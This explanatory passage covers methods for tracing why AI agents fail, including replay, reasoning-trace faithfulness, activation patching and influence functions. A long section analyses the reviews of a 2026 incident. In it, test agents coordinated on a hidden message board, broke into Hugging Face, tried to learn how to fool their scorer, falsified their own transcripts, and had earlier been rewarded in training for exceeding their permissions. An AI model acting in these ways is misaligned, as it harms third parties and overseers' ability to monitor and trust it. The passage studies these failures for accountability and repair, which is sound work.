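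If the trace doesn't mention her tone, he learns less. Say he thinks beforehand that there is a 50% chance that it influenced the refund. Suppose also that the model admits such influences 25% of the time, the rate Chen and others found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and never mentions an influence that had no effect. The chance that her tone mattered, given a silent trace, is then

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.43

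The silence has barely moved his estimate. With an admission rate of 90%, it would fall to 9%.

The supervisor will rarely know how often the model acknowledges an influence, because the rate varies with the influence as well as the model. In Young's tests, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of the hints about the grading system that had changed its answers, but only 24.2% of those from the professor. When a reasoning trace doesn't mention a suspected plan, that is stronger evidence against the plan if it would have required a calculation too long for the model to do without writing it out. A customer's anger can influence a refund without any calculation, so the supervisor would learn more from rerunning the case with a polite complaint than from the trace's failure to mention the anger.

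## Finding the cause: the step, the model's internals, the training data

A reviewer needs an idea of what to change before rerunning a case with something changed. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent's mistake into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt and harness. Contextual factors arise in the particular use, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or misleading information. Cognitive errors are lapses in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. Ezell and colleagues use that term for flaws visible in the agent's behaviour, without claiming that the agent has a mind like a person's.

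All three groups offer candidates for the $480 refund:

| Group | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| System | The system prompt doesn't tell the agent to check a policy's date; the harness passes on only one search result; training rewarded generosity to unhappy customers |
| Contextual | Someone left the March policy in the document store |
| Cognitive | The agent overlooked a date on the policy (observation), assumed the policy was still in force (understanding) or misplaced a decimal point (action) |

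Several of these causes can contribute to the same incident. Ezell and colleagues describe a chain in which system and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to the harm. For example, an outdated file may do no damage until an agent fails to check its date. Each group of causes also has a different possible repair, such as retraining the model, deleting the file or adding a check before payment.

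Classifying a cause doesn't establish it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. One scheme it reviews, Goals, Methods and Failures, has reviewers mark each label as "known" or "potential". Everything in the table is only "potential" until someone runs a test.

### Replaying from a logged step

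To test the document, the supervisor can run the replay suggested earlier, restarting the case just after the policy search. He connects the agent to a mock payment system, so that his tests don't pay out hundreds of real refunds. He then lets the agent continue 100 times with nothing changed, and 100 times for each change he wants to test. With invented rates, the results might be:

| What the supervisor changed | Runs out of 100 that refunded $480 |
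|---|---|
| Nothing | 97 |
| The complaint, reworded politely | 97 |
| The layout of the March policy, with the same rules | 96 |
| The policy, from March to September | 2 |

The error nearly disappears when the agent reads the September policy. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 88 to 97 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The third row is a control that tests whether any edit to the document would have changed the result. The customer's tone made no difference, even if the agent cited it in its reasoning trace.

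*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool for running such tests. One of its examples is also a refund agent, which is misled by instructions hidden in a customer's message. At a given step, the tool can resample the agent's action, force a particular action, replace the result of a tool call, edit the history the agent sees, or switch to another model from that step on. Shah points out that the step that issues the refund is usually the wrong one to blame, because it only carries out a decision the agent made earlier.

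The tool finds the step where the agent committed itself by redrawing each action in turn and letting the run continue many times. But redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so an irrelevant first step can seem to matter when the improvement came from a later decision turning out differently. Shah's rule is to choose the last step at which redrawing still clearly changes the outcome.

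This rule wouldn't help much with the coffee machine. After reading the March policy, the agent pays $480 almost every time, so redrawing its decision changes little. If the search always returns the same file, redrawing the search changes nothing either. To find this cause, the supervisor has to replace the tool's result.

Some failures happen only when two steps go wrong together, and testing one step at a time then gives each too much or too little blame. Shah divides the blame for such failures among the steps using Shapley values, the method used earlier to divide a loan score among its inputs. In an artificial failure of this kind, the tool gave the two steps blame scores of 0.44 and 0.45, and gave almost nothing to a third, irrelevant step. The exact total was 0.91. Shah validated the method only on artificial cases like this one, in which Shah had planted the answer.

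A replay also has to start from the right state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with an agent that followed fixed rules, so that no language model could add randomness. The agent's tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states and restored each of them. Restored copies of the same state always behaved identically, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one. The saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they included it, every copy matched the original.

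Reviewers would have missed this fault if they had only compared the copies with each other or checked whether the agent finished its task, because the final results never differed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want reviewers to compare an unedited replay with the original run, and report how well the two agree, before interpreting an edited replay. They found no earlier replay method for which anyone had reported this agreement. When the language model runs on a shared server, exact agreement may be impossible, and the reviewer then has to compare how often each outcome occurs.

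They also distinguish what the agent has read from what has happened in the world. If the supervisor started his replay after the payment, swapping in the September policy would change the agent's instructions, but the $480 would still be missing from the account. The agent would face a combination that could never have arisen in practice, so its behaviour would be hard to interpret.

### Which sentences in a reasoning trace matter

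The same method works within a reasoning trace. For *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues took a 14-billion-weight model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They collected one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. At each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second set they kept only continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning, since the model often wrote the same thing again in other words. The importance of a sentence S was

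D( answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after S )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if they are the same.

Sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt, such as those beginning "Wait", mattered more on average than sentences that did calculations. An older test, in which researchers interrupt the trace and force an immediate answer, had suggested the opposite. That test makes calculations look important because the answer changes once they are finished. But a calculation may follow almost inevitably from an earlier plan, and if it is removed, the model will usually redo it.

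For example, one problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began working towards 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five sixes. The answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The multiplication was correct, so a reviewer correcting such a mistake would want to find where the model chose its approach.

The study covered only 20 traces, mostly from one model. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so at 100 continuations per sentence, analysing a single trace can take more than 14,000 continuations.

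### Naming the step without a replay

Because replay takes a lot of resources and is often impossible, many reviewers ask a language model to read the transcript and name the step that went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, Who&When, with 184 labelled failures from 127 systems in which several agents take turns on a task.

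Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction, with everything before it unchanged, would turn failure into success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ(i,t) be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected. The error is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

When a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause. Testing whether an error was decisive would mean correcting it and observing the result, but three experts instead assigned the labels by reading the logs and judging what a correction would have done. They spent a combined 84 hours on this and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

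The researchers gave GPT-4o the whole log at once, or one step at a time, or had it repeatedly choose which half contained the error. These are the averages over short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step | Tokens used on a long log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |
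| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% | – |

The best method for finding the step barely beat guessing. On the longest logs (93 to 130 steps), all three methods scored close to zero. They were better at identifying which agent made the most decisive errors across all the long logs, so a developer could still learn which component to work on first.

Newer models do considerably better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted current models directly. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the right step in 52% of short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39% of long ones. The runners-up on long logs scored 36%, but the percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs, so Opus 4.8's lead would be a single log.

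Another approach feeds the transcript to a language model and uses the model's activations instead of its answer. *ReCast* (2026), by Jin, Wang and colleagues, trains a small network to score each step from these activations. It found the right step in 45% of 124 short logs and 33% of 58 long ones, compared with 32% and 19% for GPT-5.6 Luna reading one step at a time. Zheng and colleagues used different logs, so the two sets of results don't show which approach is better.

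ReCast scored 91% on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. The benchmark's designers inserted a single error into each run and let the run continue, which makes the labels more reliable. But ReCast was trained on other runs from the same benchmark and may have learned what inserted errors look like. It scored lower on the original Who&When, where it was trained on a separate collection.

Zheng and colleagues also found that simple classifiers trained on the activations of small models located the error in 37% to 48% of short logs, while the same models located it in only 11% to 24% when asked. They conclude that the models know the answer but "won't say" it. But only the classifiers had learned from labelled examples, so part of the gap may come from patterns in the benchmark. Jin and colleagues found that always naming the first step was right in 16% of short logs.

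A judgement from the transcript, however accurate, cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from a collection of attacks on agents. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the test tasks that could be classified. The first figure alone therefore does not show that agents trust such responses too readily. After adjustment, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data showed no clear difference.

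### Tracing the answer inside the model

A replay can show that the March policy led to the payment, but it treats the model as a single unit. Activation patching looks for the calculations that connected the two. A reviewer with white-box access would:

1. run the model with the March policy and with the September policy, saving its activations both times;
2. run it with the March policy again, but replace the activations at one layer and one token with those from the September run;
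3. measure how far the probability of a $480 refund falls;
4. repeat this for other layers and tokens.

The two versions should differ in as few words as possible, so that their tokens line up. The share of the effect that passes through the patched point is

(p(March) − p(patched)) / (p(March) − p(September))

If the probabilities were 0.97 with the March policy, 0.02 with the September policy and 0.30 after the patch, the share would be (0.97 − 0.30) / (0.97 − 0.02), or about 71%. The shares for different points don't have to add up to 100%, because the same information can pass through several points.

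In 2022, Meng and others used a version of this method to find where the model GPT-2 XL retrieves facts. They scrambled the name "Space Needle" so that the model no longer placed the tower in Seattle, then restored its original activations a few at a time. For facts like this one, restoring the middle layers at the last token of the name was often enough to bring back the right answer. But in 2023 Hase and others found that knowing which layer this tracing picked out was almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit to change the fact. A developer who has traced where information passes through a model may therefore still not know where to repair it.

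A model draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence of a reasoning trace and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. The results correlated positively with those from their replays in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Some disagreement is natural because blocking attention aims to isolate direct effects, while replays also include indirect ones. Blocking may also put the model into a state it would never reach in normal use.

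Patching shows where an effect passes but not what the activations there represent. Attribution graphs are meant to show what they represent. Researchers first train a substitute for part of the model, built from many thousands or millions of patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a rhyme. (Researchers call these patterns features, but unlike the loan model's features, the patterns are not inputs.) For one prompt, they then calculate how much each active pattern contributed to later ones and to the next token, and draw the strongest contributions as a graph. To check the graph, they suppress or replace a pattern in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

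Lindsey and others at Anthropic published such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated patterns for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas patterns with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. Another graph showed the model adding 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Reviewers could compare this explanation with evidence about the calculation itself and see that it was wrong.

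The researchers said these graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only part of what happened. The graphs show anything the substitute model fails to reproduce as an unexplained error. In a companion study of a smaller model, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original only about half the time.

The graphs also treated the model's attention as fixed. They could show the effects of attending to the words "full refund", but not why the model attended to those words instead of the date at the top of the page. Someone investigating the refund would most like to know that reason. Each graph also covers only one token, and an agent's run may contain thousands.

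### Tracing the behaviour to training data

To learn why the model trusts an undated or outdated policy in the first place, its provider would have to look at the training data. The direct test is to remove some examples, retrain the model and compare the two versions. Doing this for every suspect example would cost far too much, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate the result without retraining. The influence of a training example z on some measured output f is

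influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, and the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts example z. The output f could be the log-probability of a $480 refund. The symbol ∇ gives a list of slopes, one per weight, each showing how quickly a quantity changes as that weight changes. H, the Hessian, describes how the slopes of the average training loss change as the weights move, and so how sharply a given adjustment would raise that loss.

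Read from right to left, the formula starts with the direction in which the example pushes the weights. It enlarges this push in directions where the training loss rises slowly and shrinks it where the loss rises steeply, then converts the result into a change in the output. Removing one of N examples should change f by about −1/N times the influence.

A model with one weight illustrates the method and its error. Suppose the weight is trained to be as close as possible to 1, 2 and 9, with half the squared distance as the loss. It settles at their average, 4. H is 1, the slope of the loss for the 9 is 4 − 9 = −5, and the output is the weight itself, so the influence of the 9 is 5. The formula predicts that removing the 9 will lower the weight by 5/3, to 2.33, but the weight would actually fall to 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The estimate is poor because the 9 is a third of the data. With thousands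 of examples it would be almost exact for this model, but this isn't guaranteed for a neural network.

In a large language model, the main obstacle is the size of the matrix H, which would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion weights. In 2023, Grosse and others at Anthropic applied influence functions to models of up to that size by treating each layer separately and approximating its part of H with much smaller matrices. They left out the attention layers and searched only a portion of the training data. The original theory also assumes that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum. Large models aren't trained that far, so the researchers could only estimate a small local adjustment of the weights.

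The texts that most influenced a smaller model's output often just shared words with it, while those for the largest model were more often related in theme. When the largest model answered that it did not want to be shut down, for instance, the influential texts included science fiction about a machine that wanted to survive. Reversing the order of key phrases in a training text could remove nearly all its influence. Grosse and others checked their approximations on smaller models, but did not retrain the large ones without the texts they had identified.

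Later tests gave mixed results:

- Chang and others (2024) traced facts known to an 8-billion-weight model back to its training texts. Ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact. The passages their influence method chose did more to raise the fact's probability when the researchers trained the model on them for one further step.
- Li and others (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on most of their tasks with language models, such as finding the harmful examples in a set of training data. Simply comparing the model's activations for different texts worked better.
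- Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed random portions of the data, retrained, and compared the results with their predictions. Their method, which follows the effect of each example through the entire training run, predicted the changes almost perfectly, and older methods did much worse. They tested it on image classifiers and on the later training of fairly small language models, and the training has to be exactly repeatable.

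Chang and others' result suggests that investigators should not stop at a training text that looks like the cause. A provider might find a training example in which an assistant grants a full refund under an old policy, but that example might have had hardly any effect on the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to treat attributions to training examples as indicators, not automatic proof, because in large models they are approximate, depend on assumptions and are hard for others to reproduce. The strongest confirmation is still to retrain without the suspect examples and see whether the behaviour changes.

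### Access, cost and strength of conclusion

| | Step | Model's internals | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Complete logs, a restorable state and the same model version | The weights | The weights, the training data and, to confirm, the means to retrain |
| Main cost | Hundreds of continuations per case | Expert work on one token or short passage at a time | Calculations over a very large number of texts, then retraining |
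| Strongest conclusion | Changing this item changes how often the error occurs | This internal pattern contributes to this output | Removing these examples changes the behaviour of the trained model |
| Main weakness | Doesn't explain why the model responds this way | Leaves much of the computation unexplained | Estimates may fail when someone retrains the model |

The shop can do only the first of these, which is probably enough for the refund. If the September policy cuts the error from 97 runs in 100 to 2, deleting the March file will prevent nearly all such refunds, whatever happens inside the model. But if the provider's model also follows outdated documents for hundreds of other customers, the provider can't clean up all their files, so it has a reason to find out whether training taught the model to ignore dates.

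## The reviews of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to ask what its training had taught a model after agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

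### What each reviewer could see

Hugging Face, OpenAI, and METR working with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, each reviewed the incident from different records:

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Its own platform logs, and logs from an outside sandbox the agents had used | Transcripts, infrastructure logs and the training runs behind the models | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning traces, and the messages on the board |
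| Best placed to establish | What the agents did to its systems | How the behaviour may have arisen in training | How the agents reasoned and worked together |
| Main limitation | Couldn't see the model or its reasoning | Was investigating itself | Could not examine training, safeguards or OpenAI's response |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company analysed more than 17,000 logged events. It first tried commercial language models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The analysis allowed it to reconstruct the sequence of events and identify which passwords and keys the intruder had touched. The company still didn't know which model was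 behind the attack, and considered both a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and an open model without any.

A later timeline from Hugging Face, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the detail Hugging Face had published by the end of July with how little OpenAI had published.

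The two companies identified the attacker by comparing records. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

METR and Redwood saw much more of the agents' reasoning, but they couldn't query the model that did most of the damage. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either, so the reviewers couldn't use replay to test what made its agents join the attack.

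### How METR and Redwood investigated

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. For the first two visits they had at most about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the agents' board and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of them. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

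OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the reviewers already had, that it had chosen with a simple search for the board's address. This brought the total to about 1,300. The reviewers also had over 70,000 messages and files from the board. They drew another 100 messages and got a much better result:

| Result of the search | Messages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
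| Found the agent responsible, but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

METR concludes that the agents in its collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts record a little over 90% of it. The first figure could be slightly too high, since 99 successes in a sample of 100 are also consistent with a true share of about 95%. The check also covers only agents that posted, so it would miss an agent that read the board and attacked Hugging Face without writing anything there.

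The additional transcripts changed the findings. The reviewers learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified entries in their own transcripts. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was an agent's name.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the reviewers had to estimate them. They found places where an agent had seen the real time, for example in the output of a command, and spaced the entries in between evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 and then, 20 entries later, 14:10, they allowed 30 seconds per entry. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times also tend to cluster,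 so the test provides little evidence about long stretches without any. The order of events is probably reliable for most of the attack, but not reliable enough to support every claim about which agent did something first.

### Delegating the reading to a model

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and used roughly $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free. The reviewers also ran 12 scanners, each for one kind of behaviour, over the full collection, then read selected passages themselves.

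The results depended heavily on definitions, as with other scanners. One scanner found that at least 20% of agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier versions with looser criteria gave a figure of around 50%. Another looked for agents that had thought of warning a human about the attack. It returned ten cases, of which METR counts between three and six as genuine, and none of those agents warned anyone.

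The analysis agents made mistakes that the reviewers didn't notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Their summaries were also sometimes too charitable. In one case, an agent under review used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that summarised this didn't make clear that it was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

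GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the reviewers were relying on one of the models under investigation to report on it. METR noticed no case of the model lying in its analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught one. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human team could have read the material in six days.

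Some evidence was missing. Restarts of the agents' computers had erased records of some of their activity, and some agents had communicated elsewhere. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of its infrastructure to edit or delete messages fairly easily. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed much but can't rule it out.

### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test, while METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not reached in the intended way. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, and the agents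 could have passed by submitting the answers.

METR's evidence on motive comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An analysis agent tagged 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or transcripts of earlier attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The reviewers had no time to check these labels carefully, and they found the two motives hard to separate. The labels also rest on reasoning traces, which can leave out what influenced a model. The disagreement matters for retraining because examples that teach a model not to steal answers may not teach it to stop studying and deceiving the scorer.

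### The terms of access

OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with METR. Six covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had responded. The reviewers could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR accepted the computing credit but no payment.

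METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published version. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to 30, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. METR states at the start of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, though readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

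METR also acknowledges a conflict of interest. It knew that a damaging report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and says this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models. Outsiders who want to check what the agents wrote therefore depend largely on the passages METR was able to publish.

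### OpenAI's search through its training runs

OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company now attributes the break-in to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". To find out where those strategies came from, its researchers reviewed millions of training and evaluation runs, including the reasoning traces.

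The reviews found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for going beyond what they were allowed to do. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it into its answer and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website didn't allow. It took control of the computer it was running on, used it to change the time, and was also rewarded.

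OpenAI reports that this kind of probing became more common over part of one training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

The company also looked at which tasks had led agents to the board. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model across many attempts. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

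Some of the unsolved tasks may just be hard. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30–40% of its targets can't be attacked through the intended flaw, yet only 22% remain unsolved. Either that estimate is too high or models have "solved" some of the impossible tasks by an unintended route.

### Which causal claims rest on correlation

OpenAI's main evidence that rewards made the behaviour more common is that the two occurred together. The explanation is plausible, but the model was also becoming more capable during the run and might have tried more of these routes anyway. The reviewers also relied partly on reasoning traces, so a model that began to write more openly about cheating could have seemed to cheat more. OpenAI does not report testing its explanation by retraining a model without the rewarded examples.

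The claim about communication is even weaker. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and "believes" that they generalised from this to improvised channels. It says that earlier communication during training "likely" made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents. Both are reasonable guesses, but OpenAI reports no experiment that tests them against other explanations.

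The evidence on impossible tasks is stronger because agents did not choose their tasks, so the difference is unlikely to come from some agents being more inclined to cheat. But the unsolved tasks may differ from the rest in other ways, and agents may have worked on them for longer, which would have given them more time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. Since the company set the budgets, this comparison is close to an experiment if it assigned them without regard to the task.

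OpenAI built a new test of how often models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, and used it to compare the sparse instructions used in research with the harness and system prompt that customers get. The rate with the customer version could be less than a hundredth of the rate with the research version. These results are preliminary, and because OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, it is unclear which made the difference.

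OpenAI also says that its current monitor of reasoning traces would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company improved its detection with hindsight, and catching a known incident doesn't show how often a monitor misses new ones or raises false alarms. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. On 27 June, a security tool had flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using an internal service as a message board, but the staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

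### Whether the agents altered the records

METR found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In these entries, the recorded command or result differs from what the computer actually did. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the scanner missed at least one case the reviewers already knew about. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but METR notes that more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot.

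OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The two reports came out on the same day, and METR had not seen OpenAI's beforehand. Checking OpenAI's claims was not part of the agreement.

The statements are compatible if OpenAI meant changes to entries already in the log. METR saw many agents try to edit or delete past entries, but saw none succeed by 13 July. Feeding a false result into a log as it is being written, however, leaves existing entries intact. Dai and colleagues found that hash chains cannot detect this.

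However, OpenAI's statement covers attempts to manipulate the record of tool use in general, which seems to include false results. The statement could still be correct if the company's graders and monitors use a separate record that the agents could not reach. METR guesses that a scorer checking for cheating would have read transcripts like the ones METR received. If the monitors also read such transcripts, 7% of what they read contained at least one false entry, and OpenAI's statement is wrong as written.

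The false entries could not have changed any ExploitGym scores, because the scorer didn't read transcripts. They matter more to anyone reconstructing the incident. OpenAI could settle the question by saying which records its monitors read and comparing the 96 transcripts with a log the agents couldn't access.

### What OpenAI changed in training

The technical report announces tighter network restrictions, more monitoring and a new procedure for responding to incidents, as well as changes to training. Matched to the faults the reviews found, the main training changes are:

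| Fault | Announced change |
|---|---|
| Agents earned rewards by cheating | Use reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour across more of reinforcement learning; reduce the exploitation of weak graders and tools |
| Agents broke into other organisations' systems | Teach the risks of unauthorised access and harm to third parties from the first stage of training; add more examples of such behaviour to reinforcement learning |
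| Agents followed messages from strangers on the board | Train and test models to resist manipulation through channels nobody has verified |
| Agents tried to deceive the scorer | Train models to be more honest about their actions, uncertainty and failures |
| Bad behaviour grew during a training run | Set thresholds for stopping a run, correcting it while it continues, or fixing the fault before the next one |

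OpenAI also plans to filter model-written training data more strictly and to test models it does not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its account of the incident. The closest remedy among the training changes listed in the technical report is training in honesty about failures. That would help only if an agent could admit that a task was impossible without doing worse than an agent that cheated.

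GPT-6 Astra kept to restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is weak evidence that these changes worked. OpenAI released Astra only eight days after publishing the report, which means that much of Astra's training must have come before the announcement. OpenAI also says that many of the methods were already in development before the incident.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports on OpenAI's 18 November update. By then the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, which had been a goal in August. OpenAI also said the incident had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Wider monitoring makes it easier to catch a model that misbehaves. But to find out whether the new training makes misbehaviour rarer, OpenAI would have to give the same tasks, including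 impossible ones, to models trained with and without the new training and compare the results.

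## Training on user reactions recorded in logs

OpenAI based the training changes it announced in August 2026 on what reviewers had found. Logs also contain users' reactions, which cost almost nothing to collect and far outnumber reviewers' findings. But users can reward a mistake. The coffee machine customer might well have clicked a thumbs-up after the agent paid her $480, and a provider that trained its next model to earn more reactions like hers would teach it to pay refunds the shop doesn't owe.

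### Which reactions logs hold

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a rating or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a developer infers a judgement. Developers like it partly because, as Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, point out, asking people for ratings can disrupt what they are doing. Most reactions have more than one possible meaning:

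| Reaction in the log | Usual reading | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| The user clicks a thumbs-up | The answer was good | The answer was pleasant, or the user couldn't see the mistake |
| The user edits the answer | The edited version is better | The user changed her mind about what she wanted |
| The user asks again in other words | The first answer failed | She wanted a second version to compare |
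| The user accepts a suggested line of code | The suggestion was right | It was close enough to correct by hand |
| The user leaves without a word | She gave up | She got what she needed |

Developers need a rule for turning such behaviour into labels, and the rule introduces errors of its own. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code editor plugin that records a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press the Tab key within ten seconds or makes other edits. The plugin therefore records a rejection even if the programmer has only stopped to answer the phone. A stricter measure of success counts only the suggested text that programmers accept and then keep. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that, with an update to its Copilot assistant, the acceptance rate rose by 12% and the number of accepted and retained characters rose by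 20%.

### From a reaction to a training signal

An edit gives the developer a preference pair, consisting of the model's answer and the version the user preferred. A retry can also produce one if the second answer satisfies the user. Direct preference optimisation, one stage of OLMo-3's training, uses such pairs. Rafailov and others introduced it in 2023, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) lists it among the usual methods. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the method adjusts the model to minimise

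−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

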